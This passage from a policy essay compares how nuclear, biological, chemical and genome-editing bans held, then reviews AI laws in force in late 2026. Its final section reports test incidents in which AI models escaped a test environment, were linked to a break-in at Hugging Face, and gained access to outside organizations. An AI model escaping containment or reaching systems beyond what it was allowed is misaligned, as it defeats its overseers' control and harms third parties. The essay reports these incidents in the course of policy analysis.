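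Nearly a dozen states began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of Miller's research. The NPT also took hold in those years, so the drop alone is weak evidence that American threats deterred states. But Miller found that the states most dependent on the United States were also the most likely to abstain, as one would expect if American threats deterred them. A roundtable of scholars published by ISSF, a forum on international security, found this part of his argument convincing.

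South Korea and Taiwan show how effective such dependence can be. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began to seek a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for a power reactor and the whole security relationship. South Korea canceled it in January 1976, although some research seems to have continued.

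Taiwan began its weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964, backed down under American pressure in the 1970s, and then quietly resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, fled to the United States. He had been informing the CIA for years. The Americans used his information to make Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

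Both governments had already started their programs when the United States stopped them, so sanctions can sometimes end a program if the target depends heavily on whoever makes the threat. American protection also gave them less need for a bomb. But a guarantee works only as long as the protected state believes it. Park started his program because he doubted the Americans, and France built its own bomb partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted the United States would risk its cities to save Paris.

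A threat also has to come with a believable promise, and Miller (2019) recommended giving countries prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions once they accept a bargain. Recent history gives governments reason to be wary of such promises. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine returned its Soviet warheads in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia later broke those assurances. Iran accepted limits in 2015, and the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. North Korean officials have often cited Libya to explain why they will not disarm.

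### Export controls and the Khan network

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material. A country can produce plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of uranium-235, the rare form that sustains a chain reaction. Modern plants enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Supplier countries have tried to control exports of this equipment since the 1970s.

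Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for a European enrichment business. He went home in late 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan then bought what it needed from European firms, often as separate parts that the export rules did not yet cover.

Khan later sold the same technology abroad, and it reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American and British intelligence services arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be intercepted, and Libya renounced its program two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and the Pakistani president pardoned him the next day.

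Export controls therefore failed to stop many purchases, but they still forced buyers to use middlemen, pay high prices and accept parts that might not work. Libya had made very little progress when it gave up its program, and inspectors found much of the equipment it had bought still in crates. A set of stolen designs was far more useful to Pakistan, which had trained engineers and a strong reason to persist.

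R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the State Department, doubts that controls on technology can do much more. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now within reach of nearly all states. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He found that today's export policies would not have stopped them.

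*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's article that shows how much easier it has become to enrich uranium for a bomb. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

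Such a plant is also extremely hard to detect. If so many countries could build one and so few have, difficulty can't be the main reason for their restraint. Kemp concludes that policymakers may have to return to the question of why governments want the bomb.

Kemp counts countries that acquired centrifuges, but a country with centrifuges may still be far from having a bomb. The troubles of Libya and Iraq suggest that badly run governments can spend many years failing at things a competent team would find fairly easy. But Kemp and Miller largely agree on the main point, that sanctions and security guarantees work by changing motives, and that most governments that considered the bomb had motives that could be changed. So the premise that neither argument nor threat can move a determined builder is usually false for states.

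### Four states that went ahead

Nonproliferation did fail to stop a few states. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons against the wishes of the United States, and in each case the United States or another power cared more about some other goal than about stopping them.

Israel suffered the least for building the bomb. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Kennedy insisted on inspections, but the Israelis hid their underground plutonium separation plant from the American inspectors. By about 1967 Israel probably had its first weapons. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reportedly agreed that the United States would stop pressing Israel as long as it neither tested a bomb nor announced that it had one. Nixon evidently saw little point in quarreling with a friendly country that already had the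 bomb.

India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the supplier countries set up a group to coordinate their export rules. India lost decades of nuclear trade, which slowed its power program. When India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted them within about three years. By 2008 American officials saw India as a counterweight to China and persuaded the suppliers to trade with India again, although it still had not signed the NPT.

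Pakistan wanted the bomb more desperately. In 1971 it lost a war with India and more than half its population, when East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, had said years earlier that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to match an Indian bomb. The United States cut off aid in April 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Americans needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so in 1981 they offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. They cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan could build a bomb. It tested several in 1998 and came under more sanctions, most of which the United States lifted after September 11, 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again.

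North Korea has suffered the most for its nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1985 and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United Nations imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and in 2016 and 2017 widened them to cover most of its exports. The regime let its people bear the hardship. It had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China, which feared a collapse on its border, kept it supplied. North Korea could also shell Seoul, the South Korean capital, which made an attack on its reactors very risky. The ISSF roundtable notes that Miller and the political scientist Vipin Narang have written about why most theories of international relations failed to account for North Korea's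 success.

None of these governments ignored the consequences altogether. Israel kept quiet about its weapons, India waited 24 years between tests, and Pakistan built its bomb in secret to keep American aid. Pressure changed how they pursued the bomb and sometimes slowed them down. To stop them, the United States would probably have had to put nonproliferation ahead of nearly everything else it wanted from them, and in North Korea's case it would have needed China to do the same.

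### Bombing the plants

A government can also try to destroy a program before it produces a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which states bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities, and describes actual attacks as relatively rare. American officials, for instance, considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test but decided against it.

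In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. The historical evidence doesn't clearly show that the strike worked, though many people regard it as the model of a successful preventive strike because Iraq never got the bomb. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

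Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. But *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the strikes on Iraq and Syria set both countries back for much longer than technical problems would have. Iraq's lack of a bomb today doesn't settle the disagreement, because the war and inspections that followed its 1990 invasion of Kuwait ended its program before anyone could see whether it would succeed.

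Syria is a better example for those who favor strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed the reactor that North Korea had helped build and the IAEA had missed. Syria cleared away the ruins and is not known to have tried again. It depended on foreign help and had few nuclear experts of its own, whereas Iraq had a large staff of scientists who could start over. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly argues that limited strikes may halt a program for a time, but that a country with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder and moving the work underground.

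### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran has advanced skills, and it had many years to prepare for an attack. The IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organized weapons program until 2003, though Iran has always insisted its nuclear work is peaceful. Under the 2015 agreement, it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and accepted strict inspections. After the United States withdrew, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

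By the spring of 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb almost immediately. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and would have noticed, and making even a crude bomb would probably have taken months more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*.

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). They also ended the inspections there. Iran had told the IAEA about a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack, and inspectors were due to see it the day the bombing began. Seventeen months after the bombing, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was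 or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

The larger worry is the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which its head, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Before the strikes, Iran stored nearly all of it as a gas in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Such canisters are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify Iran's stock since the bombing began.

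The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Strikes in the war that followed also hit nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. A memorandum in June brought a ceasefire and was meant to lead to nuclear talks. The draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum expired on August 17 without a settlement.

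Experts disagree about how much the attacks achieved. In May the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that they had seriously damaged Iran's ability to turn its uranium into a weapon, by wrecking facilities and killing key personnel (summarized in Vilches Arguello (2026), *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Specialists consulted for Jacobson (2026), *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'*, thought that the 2025 strikes had set the program back but that the 2026 war had not weakened it further. Richard Nephew of Columbia University judged that Iran could probably produce a bomb in a couple of years even if it had to start from scratch, because of what its scientists had learned.

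Matthew Bunn of Harvard University told Jacobson that Iran's new and more radical leadership probably wanted nuclear weapons more than ever, to deter another attack. If he is right, the strikes, like the one on Osirak, reduced the country's means of building a bomb but strengthened its motive. It is too early to be sure, because a government that has lost its plants and many of its scientists may instead decide that another attempt would be too dangerous.

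By November 2026 the threat of further strikes had become an obstacle to inspection. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that American and Iranian officials were quietly negotiating again. Washington was also offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that there was still much it did not know.

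### What carries over to AI

Some of the conditions that made nonproliferation possible also exist for AI. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centers are at least as conspicuous as Oak Ridge was, though this doesn't settle whether a determined builder can be denied the chips. Countries that depend on the United States or China for chips, cloud computing or military protection might give up a dangerous project under the same kind of pressure that worked on South Korea and Taiwan. The evidence on sanctions suggests that threats work better when made early, before a government has spent heavily and built up a staff with an interest in continuing.

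But nonproliferation mostly consisted of strong states restraining weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT after China's test in 1964 surprised them, and neither gave up its own weapons. The United States and China are the countries closest to superintelligence. No outside power could threaten either of them the way the United States threatened South Korea, so they would have to restrain each other.

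Delaying nuclear programs was valuable because governments changed in the meantime. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry after their military rulers left office, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs as apartheid ended. Delaying an AI project might give researchers time to learn how to control such systems, or give rivals time to reach an agreement. The delay would achieve less if everyone just waited and then resumed.

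AI's commercial value makes it harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, which is the bargain the NPT offers. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, because civilian programs attract monitoring and give a government more to lose from sanctions. A commercial AI industry might expose a country to pressure in the same way. However, the most profitable AI systems may also be the ones that lead towards superintelligence, so a company could get very close to building one while doing entirely legal business.

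Inspectors would also find it harder to know what to look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh uranium. There is no agreed measure of how much computing or capability would be enough for a superintelligence.

Khan could sell designs and parts, but uranium can't be copied, so each of his customers still had to build a plant and run it for years to get enough material for a weapon. A finished AI system is a set of files. A thief could run it on suitable computers without repeating the training, so a single leak could do more damage than Khan's whole network.

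The world has also survived nine nuclear powers, because a state that gets the bomb can still decide not to use it, and no state has used one in war since 1945. The makers of a superintelligence they could not control might have no such choice once they had built it, so a policy that stopped two-thirds of the states that considered building one could still fail.

Kemp's history of uranium enrichment suggests that governments can't count on enrichment plants being large and visible. The smallest useful plant shrank from 44 acres to the size of a school cafeteria in about twenty years. If the computing needed to train a dangerous AI falls similarly, governments will have only a limited time to find such projects by looking for huge data centers.

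## How well have bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and human genome editing held?

Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but they would have much less to look for with germ weapons, nerve agents and edited embryos. The tanks that grow vaccines can also grow anthrax, some pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents, and a good fertility clinic has much of the equipment for editing an embryo. AI presents the same problem, because nearly all the computers and skills it requires also have peaceful uses.

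| Ban | What stays legal | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Vaccines, medicines and defensive research | Nobody, though members may complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Industrial, agricultural and medical chemistry | An international inspectorate in The Hague |
| National laws against starting a pregnancy with an edited or cloned embryo | Gene therapy for patients and, in many countries, research on embryos | Each country's medical regulators and police |

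### The germ weapons treaty and the Soviet Union

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins as weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned weapons research and set up a way to check compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and was already destroying its stocks, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, and in 1975 it announced that it had no biological weapons while it was building the largest program of its kind in history.

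The Soviet biological weapons program involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was officially a pharmaceutical agency. Ken Alibek, once its first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir, *Biohazard*. The scientists used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and tried to combine viruses.

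*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the Soviet program's expansion partly to distrust. Soviet intelligence officers told weapons scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their own program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that an American deception campaign may have strengthened this belief, although the available Politburo records don't mention it.

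Personal ambition also played a part. By the late 1960s the older Soviet program had stagnated, and commanders were reportedly thinking of closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics. He supposedly said that the party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. If they were right, he helped to create a serious danger in order to fund his research field.

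Few of the program's staff were told its purpose. At one virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive, and the others heard cover stories about civilian or defensive research. Many probably guessed the truth, but nobody exposed the program to the outside world for some 17 years. This suggests that employees may not quickly reveal a dangerous AI project, at least in a police state.

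Even a deadly accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was breaking the ban on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible for years. Other members of the treaty could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

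Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, revealed the secret program when he defected to Britain in 1989. It was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments privately asked Moscow to settle the matter quietly, because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to stop. Foreign experts visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories. Russian officials later went back to denying that the program had been offensive.

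The treaty therefore restrained the United States, which had already decided to stop, and left the Soviet Union with no serious competitor. But it also forced the Soviet Union to hide its program even from most of the people working on it, and gave the Americans and British a promise to hold Yeltsin to. No government today openly says it has germ weapons, whereas most nuclear powers publicize their arsenals.

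Inspectors might have done better, judging by their work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They found that in a single year Iraq had imported about 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, and it revealed much more after a senior official defected the next month. But these inspectors had unusual powers, which Iraq had accepted only after losing the war.

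In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said it would expose commercial and defense secrets without reliably catching cheaters. (Hughes mistakenly wrote that the United States left the convention itself that year.) In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system.

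### What inspectors added to the chemical ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them. Iraq had joined it, but used mustard gas and nerve agents on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s and faced few consequences.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations and watch members destroy the weapons. Inspectors also visit ordinary factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Members declared about 72,000 metric tons, most of it Russian or American. Russia had destroyed nothing by April 2001, partly because its parliament had not provided the money, but it finished in 2017. The United States destroyed the last declared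 stocks in July 2023. Nobody outside Russia can be as sure what happened to all the Soviet biological weapons.

The prospect of chemical weapons inspections even affected the Soviet germ program. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed biological weapons because it expected a chemical treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. It set deadlines for destroying the germ stocks and the machines that filled the bombs. Fear of inspection achieved more than the 1972 promise had, although the military obtained repeated extensions and research on new weapons continued.

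Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, but hidden ones are much harder to find. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself with Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle. In 2020 someone used a similar poison on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

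Syria cheated on a much larger scale. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government handed over about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals but kept some back. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people. Government forces also used chlorine repeatedly. The OPCW investigated and blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but Assad kept what he had hidden. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with chemical weapons.

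Disarmament probably still saved lives in Syria, because without it Assad would have had far more sarin to use in the years of war that followed. The convention also lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, partly because governments feared embarrassment if an inspection they demanded found nothing.

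Such a treaty can also help against small groups, because it requires each member country to make the forbidden acts crimes under its own law. When Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin, no Japanese law specifically prohibited it. Japan passed one in April 1995, a month after the subway attack. An earlier law could have given the police a reason to search the cult's buildings before the attack.

### Edited babies

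In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect most people. The girls' father had the virus, but doctors already had safe ways to keep him from passing it on. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody knew what other effects they might have. A third edited child was born in 2019.

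More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practicing medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed up to seven years in prison for them.

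He had not expected to become an outcast. He had hired a publicist and prepared videos for the announcement, and apparently hoped that people would admire him as they had admired the pioneers of in vitro fertilization (IVF). He was a well-meaning builder who overrated the benefits of his project. Several American scientists had known of his plans and some had urged him to stop, but none made the plans public, and their disapproval did little to protect the twins.

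The punishment and the outcry may have discouraged others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to do so.

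Attitudes had begun to change by 2025, when at least two American companies set out to make embryo editing safe enough for parents to use. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors who included Sam Altman. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur once married to He Jiankui, cofounded the other, Manhattan Genomics. Both companies said they wanted to prevent serious inherited diseases and would do careful research first. In May 2025 three professional societies in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. The threat of disgrace and prison may deter fewer people now that embryo editing can attract investors as well as ruin a career.

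### Why has nobody cloned a person?

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. In 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed to have produced one but never offered proof, and no credible case has followed.

Law doesn't fully explain this. Dozens of countries forbid cloning a baby, but the United States has no federal law that clearly does so. The FDA does say, though, that nobody may try without its permission. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding.

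Danger and low demand have probably done more than bans to prevent human cloning. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys from fetal cells. They placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Similar results in women would cause a great deal of suffering, and most infertile couples have better options. By contrast, companies openly sell cloned dogs for around $50,000 each, because customers want them and few people object strongly enough to stop the trade.

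Reputation is still part of the answer, because the people best able to clone a human being work in hospitals and universities that would dismiss them for it. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, considers human cloning and genetic modification striking examples of restraint. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that many countries have barely used these technologies, without any explicit agreement between them, even though doing so might make a country more competitive. But that advantage would take at least twenty years, since the children would have to grow up first, whereas a government may expect an advantage from AI within months.

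### The study of technologies nobody built

Grace suspects that many people who worry about AI treat a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. Her broader argument is that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people think. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that if a superintelligence would destroy the people who built it, they have no more reason to build one than to build any other useless machine. That is reassuring only if the builders will recognize the danger in time and don't want the destruction.

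AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
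- Nuclear power has met bans in some countries and expensive safety rules in others. In the United States, such rules have raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. Ethics boards rarely approve such trials.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes that social norms can be powerful, especially when they back up an enforceable regulation. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose its standing with doctors as well as pay a fine. But such norms can depend on a few people. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the eminent chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject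 grew more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anybody was tempted to cool the planet. Doing so would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them all for it. AI companies expect to collect a large share of the value they create, so AI is much more tempting.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives some of his examples, which range from weapons that spread radioactive dust to an early Soviet version of the internet. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

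Maas thinks restraint was more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they planned and then abandoned. This is a fair point, but his list and AI Impacts' are biased in the other direction, because they collect cases of restraint without counting how often people pursued similarly tempting technologies. Some of the cases may also have little to do with restraint. For example, Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well.

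Secret violations are another source of error. A 1985 list of technologies that people had chosen not to pursue might well have counted Soviet germ weapons as a success for restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names biological weapons, chemical weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that its staff have not investigated. This work shows that people sometimes leave valuable technologies alone, but not yet how often, or how likely they would be to do so with AI.

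### Does banned work move abroad?

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hughes objected that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. Fertility medicine offers some support for this. In 2016 John Zhang, a doctor from New York, used DNA from three people to help a Jordanian couple have a healthy child. American rules did not allow the procedure, so he did it in Mexico, where he said there were "no rules". The company Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

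But work that moves abroad doesn't always continue at the same pace. Zhang's trip led to one baby but didn't start an industry, and human cloning isn't known to have become established anywhere, though people have had decades to look for a country that would allow it. Specialists may not move either. Many Soviet weapons scientists lost their pay and prospects in the 1990s, and Iran tried hard to recruit them, but researchers have identified only about a dozen who went to Iran, none of them from the four main Biopreparat institutes. A large AI project would be harder to move than a clinic because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, though a government might be willing to supply both.

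Hughes also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent for giving up AI, because no country had stopped peaceful biotechnology. He was right that the ban covered a purpose rather than a whole science. This helped make the ban acceptable, but it also made compliance hard to check, since a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory may differ mainly in what their directors intend. Hughes saw no clear line between safe and dangerous AI research either.

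Lawmakers drew a clearer line for gene editing. A doctor may edit a patient's blood cells, and in many countries a scientist may edit an embryo in a dish, but nobody may use that embryo to start a pregnancy. Pregnancies involve patients, clinics and eventually a child, so they are hard to hide forever. But because the line comes so late, all the earlier research can continue, which makes the final step easier every year. A ban on only the last step before superintelligence might likewise leave a company one training run away from breaking it. An earlier line would be safer, but it would forbid more useful work and companies would fight it harder.

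### Where bans held and where they leaked

Bans held best where the people able to break them had little to gain. Chemical weapons do limited damage to soldiers with masks and protective suits, which made it easier for the great powers to destroy theirs. Assad kept some to use against rebels and civilians who had no such protection. Ovchinnikov and his allies stood to gain careers and laboratories from biological weapons, whatever the army thought of the weapons. Maas finds that countries have often dropped a technology when it offered no profits during its development, when a single institution controlled it or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

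Violators were also easier to catch when they wanted recognition. He Jiankui announced his offense, as scientists generally must if they want credit. The Soviet government wanted an advantage over its rivals, so it kept its weapons program secret. An AI researcher who hopes for fame may be as easy to find as He Jiankui was, but a state that wants military power or a cult that wants a catastrophe would have no reason to publish.

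Inspections helped most with large, declared stocks. Hidden programs usually came to light through a defector, a victim or the fall of a government, so protecting people who report violations may be as useful as hiring more inspectors. Other governments must then be willing to act. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons when it feared an American attack, but Soviet leaders faced only private complaints.

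The world could survive the violations of all these bans. Three edited children do not endanger anyone else, and even the sarin Assad kept could kill only the people it reached. A ban on superintelligence might have to hold much better than the one on chemical weapons, because the world might not survive a single violation.

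## What do today's AI laws and pledges do to a developer who will not comply?

No country appears to have made it a crime to build a dangerous superintelligence. Most AI rules in force in December 2026 apply to companies that sell or release models, and require them to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report accidents. These rules give governments some leverage over a company that wants to stay in business, but very little over a developer who works in secret.

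| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a company risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had power to enforce it against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | A fine of up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
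| China's rules on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Warnings, suspension of the service and penalties under other laws |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | No legal penalty |

### Europe's new powers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also allows fines for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing to let officials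 examine a model.

Companies can't avoid a fine by refusing to cooperate. But the maximum fine is the same for hiding a violation as for committing one, so a company that has committed a serious violation may lose little by hiding it.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, was hiring 38 more people when its powers took effect. It can interview company staff and has set up a tool for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026). A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with AI companies. In August it sent requests for information to more than 30 of them, which Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* calls its first regulatory move under the Act.

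The first hard case involves two companies that reported themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three other organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than four months had passed since the disclosures, and a company that concealed such an incident would probably gain much more time.

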